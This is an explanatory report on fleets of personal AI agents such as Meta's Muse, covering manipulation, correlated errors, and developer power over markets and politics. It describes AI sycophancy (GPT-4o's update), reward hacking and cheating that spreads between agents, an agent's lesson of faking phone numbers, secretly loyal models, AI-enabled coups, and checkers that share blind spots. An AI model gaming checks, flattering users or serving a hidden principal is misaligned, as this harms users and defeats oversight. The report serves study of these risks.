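The conflict between Ruth's wish and her long-term interest is harder, because the agent has to infer that interest and may be wrong. She may, for example, have given up the idea of time off. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. A reminder helps someone who forgot, but it pressures someone who refused the medicine because of side effects. Ding and colleagues argue that developers should judge such agents by whether people benefit and keep control of their lives, and should not count engagement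 or dependence as success.

Meta's public promises cover only some of these conflicts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that the company says Muse conversations will stay away from advertising. Meta also told TIME that it does not share Muse data with its advertising system. These promises should prevent Meta from using Ruth's chats to choose the adverts she sees on Instagram, but they don't cover how Muse chooses between two shops. An agent could favour a business partner without showing an advert or sending any data elsewhere, although there is no evidence that Muse does this.

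The advertising promise also doesn't limit how often Muse contacts people or how attached they become to it. Meta restricts Muse to adults, which protects children but not lonely adults. When Zuckerberg described Muse's success to investors, he cited daily use and purchases. Both would rise if Muse became more useful, but also if it became better at creating dependence or selling things.

### Telling help from manipulation

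Ruth's agent has learned that she agrees to most suggestions after 10 p.m. At 10.15 one evening, it could send either of these messages:

> You asked me to remind you about the £50 for your savings. Shall I move it now?

> You've had a hard week and you deserve a break. The spa hotel has one room left at this price. Shall I book it?

Suppose the hotel has plenty of rooms and pays the developer a commission. The hotel message is then manipulative by almost any definition, because it contains a lie, relies on her tiredness and hides who benefits. The savings reminder is true and serves a goal she chose.

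If the hotel really had one room left and paid no commission, the case would be less clear. One test is whether the message would still work if Ruth knew why the agent chose that form and timing. She would probably not mind hearing "I'm asking now because you're usually free at this hour," but she would object to "I'm asking now because you're tired and won't check the price." Knowing the reason may not be enough to protect her. In the investment experiment, people noticed the personalised arguments and felt their influence, but still moved towards the model's recommendation.

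Even the savings reminder can fail this test. It may work in the evening because Ruth has finished her chores and the timing is convenient. But if it works because she is too tired to check whether she can spare £50 that week, the agent is bypassing her judgement, even though it is pursuing her own goal. The record of seven transfers from ten reminders would be the same in both cases.

The agent could tell Ruth about the pattern and let her choose the time. It could also ask her the next morning whether she is still glad she made the transfer, and set r according to her answer. If she regrets four of the seven evening transfers, the evening reminders have helped her three times in ten, no more often than the morning reminders appeared to help.

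## How one fault or one change reaches millions of agents

Ruth's agent holds information about her that no other agent has, but it shares its base model, software and standing instructions with millions of others. A fault can be in the base model from the start, arrive in an update, or spread when agents learn from one another's work. Researchers have good evidence that models make the same mistakes, and incidents at OpenAI and xAI in 2025 showed how quickly an update can change a product's behaviour. The evidence on how faults spread between agents is newer and comes mostly from programming tasks.

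### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Suppose a fleet has N agents, each with a probability p of making an error on a given day. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i makes an error and 0 if it does not, so that each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of c, each pair has a covariance of c × p(1 − p). To get the variance of the share of agents in error, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances, then divide by N²:

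variance = p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)c]

Muse had about 4 million users in early October, according to TIME. If each user's agent had a 1 per cent chance of making an error each day, there would be 40,000 errors a day on average, however correlated the errors were. The correlation determines how far a typical day departs from that average.

| Correlation c | Standard deviation of daily errors | Equivalent number of independent agents |
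|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 4,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 12,600 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 39,800 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 126,000 | 10 |

The last column gives N / (1 + (N − 1)c), the number of independent agents whose share in error would vary by the same amount. Adding agents shrinks the 1/N term but has almost no effect on the term with c, so a fleet of 40 million agents with a correlation of 0.1 would be equivalent to only ten independent agents.

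The number of daily errors can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 126,000 around an average of 40,000 means that most days have few errors and a few days have very many. For example, a shared fault might cause 436,000 agents to fail on about one day in 11, with no errors on the other days.

Developers appear not to have published the correlation between agents' errors for any fleet of personal agents. It probably changes from day to day, because the agents usually do different things. It would rise if a popular booking site changed its form and their base model misread the new one.

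### Errors that models share

Most research on shared errors compares different models' answers to the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

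Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. One pair of Llama models, in which the second seems to be the first with vision added, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. That pair is the study's closest match to a fleet of agents that run on one model and differ in their memories or in a small adapter. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so improving the models may reduce failures overall but make the remaining ones more likely to happen together.

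Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each chose a model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of the difference is legitimate, because firms with the same job description should often agree about who is unsuitable. The rest arises because the models misjudge some applicants in the same way.

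A developer can spread its agents across several base models, as OpenAI has begun to do with dots. Suppose half of the 4 million agents run on one model and half on another, and errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each half and 0.05 between the halves. The average correlation is then about 0.075, and the standard deviation of the number of errors falls only from 126,000 to 109,000.

Shared errors also make it less effective to use one model to check another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula used in the table, the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, this would have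 happened on less than one item.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If an agent and its checker each accept 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 per cent of false claims will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues found between models' written answers, 3.25 per cent will. In a test with monitors that read the models' internal activations, using a checker from another company lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both monitors accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. Making the checker more accurate would usually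 help more.

In these studies, every model judged the same items. Two agents in a fleet rarely do, so their errors are probably less correlated on an ordinary day. The results apply more directly to events that many agents face at once, and to the safety models that developers such as Meta use to monitor their agents.

### Similar answers without errors

Agents can also cause trouble when many of them make the same reasonable choice. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They turned the answers into vectors and measured cosine similarity, as an agent's memory search does. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media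 page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both replied "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* compares them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally low. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also repeat one another.

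In one of the critique's own tests, 15 newer models gave 750 answers when asked for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of those answers compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects tested, and changing the prompt made the answers more diverse. A repeated metaphor does little harm, but if 1,000 people in one town asked their agents to book a restaurant for Friday night and the agents' choices were equally similar, one restaurant would receive about 800 requests.

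### Whether personalisation restores variety

Ruth's agent and her neighbour's receive different contexts, so they should make different choices. Personal data can change the substance of an answer. In the PRISK test, nearly all the answers switched sides when the researchers reversed the user's stated opinion. It is less clear whether personalised agents would differ from one another as much as their users do.

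*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies, and had the models answer a personality questionnaire in character. To measure variety, the researchers drew a small region around each of 2,058 real people's answers and counted how many regions contained at least one persona's answers. The share ranged from 6 to 80 per cent across the models. Adding personas hardly raised it, because their answers were close to those of existing personas.

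All 1,144 personas also gave the same rating to 17 of 131 ethical scenarios when run on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Extra training for role-play narrowed the range of personalities further, although one model trained this way gave more varied answers to moral questions. The personas were lists of attributes, and years of real messages might distinguish users better.

*LLMpedia* (2026) found more variety when models wrote encyclopedia articles under different political personas. The persona changed which people an article focused on, and with GPT-5-mini it changed nearly all the section headings. Articles written under different personas still used common words such as "the" and "of" at almost the same rates, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98. The paper treats this similarity as the base model's fingerprint, but most English texts use such words at similar rates, so it is weak evidence that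 the differences between personas are superficial.

Variety may also depend on how long users have had their agents. In a simulation in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), each writer used a personal model that started as a copy of the same shared model. The writers' styles first converged, because every model pulled them towards the same starting point. As the models adapted, the writers moved back towards their own styles, and they recovered more of them when personalisation was stronger. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model with little information about its users has little basis for treating them differently.

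Personalisation therefore probably restores some variety in matters of taste, but it does much less to correct shared faults. If the base model misreads 03/04 as 3 April when an American website means 4 March, nothing in Ruth's profile will correct it. A private adapter might not help either, because Sui and colleagues found that separately trained adapters changed a model in many of the same directions.

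### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update caused the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every context. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

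The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. To see how this can happen, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the frank answer wins. If the ratings receive 40 per cent of the weight, the totals are

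frank: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68

flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training then favours flattery, even though the main signal has not changed. OpenAI also said that stored memories about a user had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Their approval was poor evidence, because training had already rewarded the model for gaining approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

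A personal agent's developer could make the same mistake with worse results. ChatGPT's users could ignore its flattery, but an agent that endorsed Ruth's impulse to buy something could also pay for it.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A developer can change every copy of a model without retraining it, because the same system prompt goes into every context. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and said that Musk, xAI's owner, was not involved. Users could point out the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed it.

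xAI's software update of 7 July had worse consequences. Released at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, it added some outdated instructions to Grok's context. These affected how Grok used other people's posts on X, the social network where it answers in public, and it began to repeat extremist views from those posts. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI then removed the code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

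Grok made its worst statements in public, where thousands of people could see and compare them. A personal agent works in private, so a small shift, such as a few extra bookings for one restaurant chain, could go unnoticed whether or not the developer intended it. Muse's users can read many of its instructions in its files, which gives outsiders a chance to notice a change in the text, but they have no similar way to read a change in the weights.

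Agents also share other software around the model. Koebler reported that Meta, before launching Muse, hurried to fix flaws in the system that keeps users' virtual machines apart. A better language model would not have removed those flaws.

### Muse's shared lessons

Agents may also pass on what they learn from their work. One instruction that TIME reviewed reads, "Muse agents across many VMs [virtual machines] teach each other through shared lessons." Meta replied that these anonymised lessons improve the product but do not pass directly between machines.

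The instruction and Meta's reply can both be accurate if a lesson goes from one agent to Meta, into a new prompt or model version, and from there to every agent. That would fit Sheasha's account, in which limited data leaves a user's machine for running the model and for telemetry (information about how the product is working). This route is slower than direct sharing and lets Meta review a lesson before it spreads. But a lesson Meta accepts can reach every agent, instead of only a few neighbouring machines.

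Suppose Ruth's agent finds that a booking site requires a phone number but accepts a row of zeros. It might record the lesson "Entering zeros completes the booking when no phone number is available." The lesson contains no personal data, so removing names would not stop it from being shared. It is also true, and a system that counted completed bookings would score it as a success. But restaurants need the number to tell customers about a cancelled table, and if thousands of agents used the trick, restaurants could not reach those customers. Meta has not said publicly how it checks lessons for this kind of problem.

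### Cheating that spreads among agents

The trick with the zeros is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on whether agents learn it from each other. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special code for the test's inputs and told the agents to report any task they could not complete, so an agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

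Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' programs and labelled each one accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

The record could have this effect because the label seems to give permission or because the cheat shows a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When lone agents were only told that the system accepted programs that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and were not told this. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, so rejecting bad work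 is not enough if other agents can still read it.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in a network, where each could see the programs of six neighbours without labels. One agent always cheated. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent.

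Warnings worked much better before the system had approved a cheat. After one warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one labelled "accepted". This suggests that a developer that collects lessons should check them before adding them to the shared product, since a later warning may have little effect.

The rate of cheating also depended on the model. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86 per cent of gpt-4.1 agents and 58 per cent of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model tested, however, and another team's study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A fleet's resistance to copying cheats may therefore change when its developer changes the base model.

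Personal agents on separate machines do not normally read one another's work, which limits how directly these results apply. Written notes also did little to spread cheating. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time in the same conversation, but a fresh agent that received only its notes did so 39 per cent of the time, close to the 32 per cent for agents whose first problem had an empty record. A note written to pass on a successful trick might spread cheating more than these did. The experimental conditions could still arise inside one user's machine, since Muse launches swarms of subagents to share a task.

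Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that picked up exploits from a message board. It cautions that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have had less influence than it seems.

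### Traits that pass through training data

Developers also train models on text from other models, which can pass on a trait that the text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to behave as if it loved a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a second model, the student, only on those numbers, and it sometimes acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student whose teacher loved cats, which might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

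Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the two models having the same base, or nearly the same one. A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why. Let the student start with weights θ₀ and the teacher have weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. For any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. One step of training to match the teacher changes the student's weights by

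Δθ = ηJᵀJδ

where η sets the size of the step. The part of this movement in the direction of δ is proportional to

δ · Δθ = η‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays level with it, whatever the training text is about. If the student has a different base model, its weights respond to the text in a different way and the argument fails. The argument covers only one small step, so it does not guarantee that a noticeable trait will appear.

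The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, the usual method for training adapters. If that is right, the main concern is an adapter that learns from another agent's output, and fully retraining the base model might be safer. The original results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are harder to explain because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

All the agents in a fleet may have the same base, so the condition is easy to meet. Suppose some agents acquire a harmful habit and their developer uses their records to train others. The developer could delete every record that shows the habit and still pass some of the habit on through the remaining records. But the teachers in the experiments had strong, deliberately chosen traits and produced all of the training data. Nobody has shown that a weak habit in a few agents would still be passed on if their records were mixed with a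 large amount of other text.

### One repair for every agent

The channels that spread a fault can also deliver the fix. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy with one change to the system prompt and restored the old model in about a day. If 500 million people had each owned a separately trained model, some would have kept the fault for months. A central developer can also fix a security flaw before most users hear of it.

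A shared model may also make fewer errors in total. Suppose it has an error rate of 0.5 per cent and a correlation of 0.1 between agents' errors, while a collection of unrelated models has an error rate of 1 per cent and independent errors. In a fleet of 4 million agents, the shared model averages 20,000 errors a day instead of 40,000, but the standard deviation of the daily total is about 89,000 instead of 200. The shared model is better if an error means an unsuitable restaurant, but if it means a mistaken bank transfer, the worst days could matter more than the average.

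Developers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. If Meta first sent an update to 1 per cent of 4 million agents, an obvious fault would affect at most 40,000 before the company stopped it. A fault that affected one agent in 10,000 would appear in about four of those 40,000 and could easily go unnoticed. Staged release also works only if developers measure the right thing, as OpenAI's trial with a small group of users showed.

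Some effects of a fault remain after the developer repairs it. If Ruth's agent had run on a sycophantic model for a weekend, it might have praised her idle remark about leaving her job and recorded that she planned to resign. Restoring the old model would not remove that record, and the agent could act on it weeks later. The developer would need to find everything its agents had recorded that weekend, so each record would need a date and the version of the model that wrote it. Meta plans to offer encryption that would prevent even Meta from reading Muse data. Meta would then have to rely on each agent to search and correct its own records.

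## How running millions of agents gives a developer power over markets and politics

A developer can deliberately change every agent it runs through the same updates that can spread an accidental fault. With millions of personal agents, it could favour one seller, or one side of a political argument, so slightly that no single user would notice. There is no public evidence that a developer of personal agents has done this. But in one experiment, people whose agents got them worse prices did not seem to notice, and researchers have trained models that conceal whose interests they serve.

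### One developer on both sides of a deal

Ruth wants a second-hand table and will pay up to £300. Omar has one to sell and will accept £200 or more. Their agents come from the same developer and run on the same model. If b is the buyer's limit, s is the seller's limit and α is the seller's share of the gain from trading, the price is

p = s + α(b − s)

An even split, with α at 0.5, gives a price of £250. At 0.9 the price is £290, and Ruth's agent can still report that it paid less than her limit. If the developer takes a 5 per cent commission, it earns £14.50 at the higher price instead of £12.50. The developer may have a stronger reason to please sellers, since a shop that sells a thousand tables a year is worth more to it than Ruth, who buys one.

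A developer could raise α in every deal by training its model to concede quickly when buying and hold firm when selling. Separate virtual machines like Muse's should prevent Omar's agent from reading Ruth's limit, but they wouldn't prevent this, because the two agents don't have to exchange any secrets.

Deals in which one developer's agents act for both the buyer and the seller are rare while few people have agents. If a share m of people use that developer's agents, and buyers meet sellers at random, its agents act for both sides in m² of deals. That is one deal in 2,500 when m is 2 per cent, and one in four when m is 50 per cent.

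English and American law have long dealt with human agents in this position. An estate agent or broker owes loyalty to the client, and one who acts for both buyer and seller must normally tell both and get their informed consent. An agent who hides the conflict can lose the commission, and the client may be able to cancel the deal. Some American states bar an estate agent from representing both sides of a sale. Consent doesn't remove the conflict, because an agent who knows that the buyer would pay £300 must either betray the buyer by telling the seller or fail the seller by keeping quiet.

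*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who moves between the parties as a matchmaker does. Ruth and Omar each think they have a representative, but the developer running both their agents is closer to a go-between. The law is unsettled on whether a human agent's duties would bind a company whose terms say it only supplies software.

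### What bargaining experiments show

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put one developer's model on both sides of every deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend, and the agents bargained in the company's Slack channels without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

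Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, without real exchanges. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. The average price was about $20, so each advantage was worth 12 or 13 per cent. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 when an Opus agent did.

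Participants rated Opus's and Haiku's deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three. Telling an agent to bargain hard did not significantly improve its prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher opening prices.

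The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods, and Anthropic did not tell any agent to favour one side. The experiment is therefore evidence that people may not notice when their agent represents them less well, but it does not show that they would miss deliberate steering. It also suggests how a developer could disadvantage some users without meaning to favour anyone. OpenAI already sends some of the dots' tasks to a cheaper model, and a company that did the same with negotiations could leave some customers with worse prices.

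Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market in which agents for customers and agents for businesses find one another, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The researchers filled it with invented customers and businesses to measure how much each side gained and how vulnerable the agents were to manipulation and bias. Because the software is open source, outsiders could test steering directly by running the same market with a neutral model and then with a tilted one, and comparing who gained.

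### How a small tilt adds up

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs 4 million agents that each direct $200 of spending a month, or $800 million in total. If the developer moved 5 per cent of that to favoured sellers, it would shift $40 million a month, or $480 million a year. Each user would account for $10 a month.

Muse had about 4 million users in early October 2026, but $200 a month per user is probably too high an estimate, since Zuckerberg's spending figure covered only engaged users who had bought something. People rarely shop through agents and mainly use them to research products, according to *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026). If only a quarter of the 4 million agents spent $200 a month each, the same tilt would move $10 million.

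Ruth would have little chance of catching it. Suppose her agent makes ten purchases a month, and the tilt raises one shop's share of them from 30 to 35 per cent. To have a four in five chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, she would need about 680 purchases, more than five years' worth. Sixty-eight users who pooled their records could collect that many in a month, but they would still have to know what the shop's share would have been without the tilt, and rule out an honest explanation such as a price cut.

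Sellers already pay to influence what shoppers see. According to Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, Amazon earned $47 billion from advertising in the first nine months of 2025. An agent that goes straight to one product skips the sponsored listings. Sellers could then shift some of that spending to the company whose agent chooses the product.

### Agents that serve users or platforms

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "platform agent" for an agent that a company such as Meta or Google controls and designs to serve the company's interests. They expect such an agent to favour the company's products, or those of businesses that advertise with the company or share revenue with it. Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and runs on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

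They think the large platforms' agents will dominate the market by default. These platforms already have the users, the data to train agents and billions of dollars of AI investment to recover, and they can buy or undercut smaller rivals. As their agents improved, more people would use them for more kinds of tasks and more important decisions, while a few chief executives kept control.

The case for advocates is clearest in a negotiation. If Ruth and Omar had agents from independent companies, and each agent served only its own client, nobody could set α for both of them. Advocates could also reduce the power of existing platforms, for example by combining several social media feeds or creating a group chat across different messaging services.

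It is harder to say who would build agents that are loyal to their users. A company that starts with loyal agents has the same profit motive as its rivals and may change direction later. Researchers also can't yet guarantee that a model will stay loyal to its user, and many people may prefer a familiar company's agent for convenience. Kapoor and colleagues accept all of this but reply that there is a range between the two kinds of agent, and that moving towards advocates would help even if nobody built a perfect one. To make that possible, they want open models, affordable computing power and rules against platforms that shut out other companies' agents.

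Amazon asked Meta to stop its AI agent, Muse, from shopping on Amazon's site. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the block to Bloomberg. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods, but it did not answer reporters' questions about the block. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

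Amazon had already fought a similar case against Perplexity, an AI search company. In August, a federal appeals court lifted a ban on Perplexity's shopping agent, saying the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). It left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but ten days later Amazon was still able to block Muse with its own software.

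The dispute is partly between two platforms. Amazon has advertising revenue and its own AI agents to protect, and Muse is Meta's agent. A rule forcing Amazon to admit outside agents would help small companies that build advocates, but it would also help Meta direct its users' spending.

### How a fleet could influence politics

Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that reads the news for its user controls what the user sees and how it is presented. Ruth might ask each morning for five stories about a plan to close her local library. Her agent could choose five accurate ones from 50 and leave out most of those that criticise the council, and she would have no false statement to notice. Hidden arguments in a chatbot had little effect over eight weeks, but an agent that selects the news has an opportunity to influence its user every day.

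An agent can also help people write to officials. A developer that opposed a bill could have its agents offer this help only to users who seemed likely to oppose it too. If 1 per cent of 4 million American users accepted, they would send 40,000 letters, or about 92 for each member of the House of Representatives. Every letter could express its sender's real opinion, but a politician who took the letters as a sample of public opinion would overestimate opposition to the bill.

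If agents advise people on votes or cast votes for them, which side their mistakes favour can matter more than how many they make. Suppose 60 out of 100 users support a proposal, and their agents vote as their users would 62 per cent of the time, as in the Stanford class. If the mistakes affect both sides equally, the proposal gets about 52 votes and passes. If the agents instead misrepresent 38 per cent of supporters and no opponents, it gets about 37 votes and fails, although 77 per cent of the votes are correct. A developer could therefore improve its agents' average accuracy and still reverse the result.

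The developer may also know what its users think but have not said in public. Muse's records include goals that users never stated, and a search across such records could show which voters in a district were undecided, or which officials at a regulator were unhappy in their jobs. A pollster, by contrast, has to ask people, who can refuse to answer. A developer's political use of such records is conjecture.

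The effect on an election would depend on how many voters used the agents. In a district with 300,000 voters, a fleet used by 2 per cent of them would have 6,000 users. If it persuaded one user in 100 to switch from one leading candidate to the other, 60 votes would move and the margin would change by 120, which would matter only in a very close race. At the same rate, a fleet used by half the voters could change the margin by 3,000.

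Developers have already influenced chatbots' political answers, intentionally or not. xAI, for example, gave Grok an instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that a leading model in public use regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. There appear to be no comparable reports about personal agents.

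### Hidden loyalties

Kwon and colleagues are concerned with models that advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, which they call the principal, without this being disclosed to users, auditors or the businesses that operate the models. If a company instead announced that its agent prefers the company's own shop, users could decide whether to accept that. The principal could be the developer, one of its executives or a foreign government, so the developer may be either the culprit or a victim.

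Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains that these loyalties vary in when they take effect and how much discretion the model has. A narrow one might make Ruth's agent recommend a certain bank whenever she mentioned a mortgage. The broadest would have the model decide, in any conversation, what would help the party it is secretly loyal to.

Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train open models to have hidden loyalties that tests of the models' answers do not reveal. A loyalty can also arise by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed reward that makes a model loyal to the company's chief executive. So if a model consults one person's views, that does not prove anyone intended it to.

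In *AI Integrity* (June 2026), Banerjee and Aarne judged that models did not yet have the intelligence, awareness of their situation or independence to scheme for someone over a long period, though they might soon. They were least worried about a general political bias, because standard tests can find it fairly easily. This is less reassuring for personal agents, because those tests don't include a user's profile and could miss a bias that appears only with certain kinds of user.

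*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes the most extreme outcome, a coup carried out with AI. People trying to seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal can stop the attempt. If AI systems did that work instead, a small group could try to make the systems loyal to itself, openly or in secret. Secretly loyal systems might also help build their successors and pass that loyalty on to them.

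Their argument is mainly about armies and governments, and shopping agents would not replace soldiers. But a fleet of these agents could still give a would-be ruler money, private information and a way to influence millions of people. Policy Gradients describes a case closer to the original argument, in which a model that favours its own developer spreads across thousands of government workstations. Researchers have demonstrated hidden loyalties in experiments, but a widely used agent that helps someone take power remains conjecture.

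### When a government gives the orders

A developer may have to carry out a government's political aims even if it has none of its own. Kapoor and colleagues note that Chinese models must follow the Communist Party's rules, although people outside the company can currently get around the resulting censorship in open models. A company that wants to keep operating in a country has a strong reason to comply with its government, even if the company's managers object.

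A government could order a developer to hand over users' records. Muse's pages also describe people who never signed up, so one user's records could show who a dissident's friends are and how close they are. The encryption Meta plans to offer would make such an order harder to carry out.

Encryption would not stop a government from ordering a developer to change its agents. The developer could update its model to leave a banned newspaper out of every summary, or to refuse to book travel to a protest. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent can enforce rules by blocking an action before it happens. Officials could change millions of agents through one company, whereas censoring a hundred newspapers means dealing with a hundred editors. If the change applied only inside the country, tests elsewhere would not reveal it.

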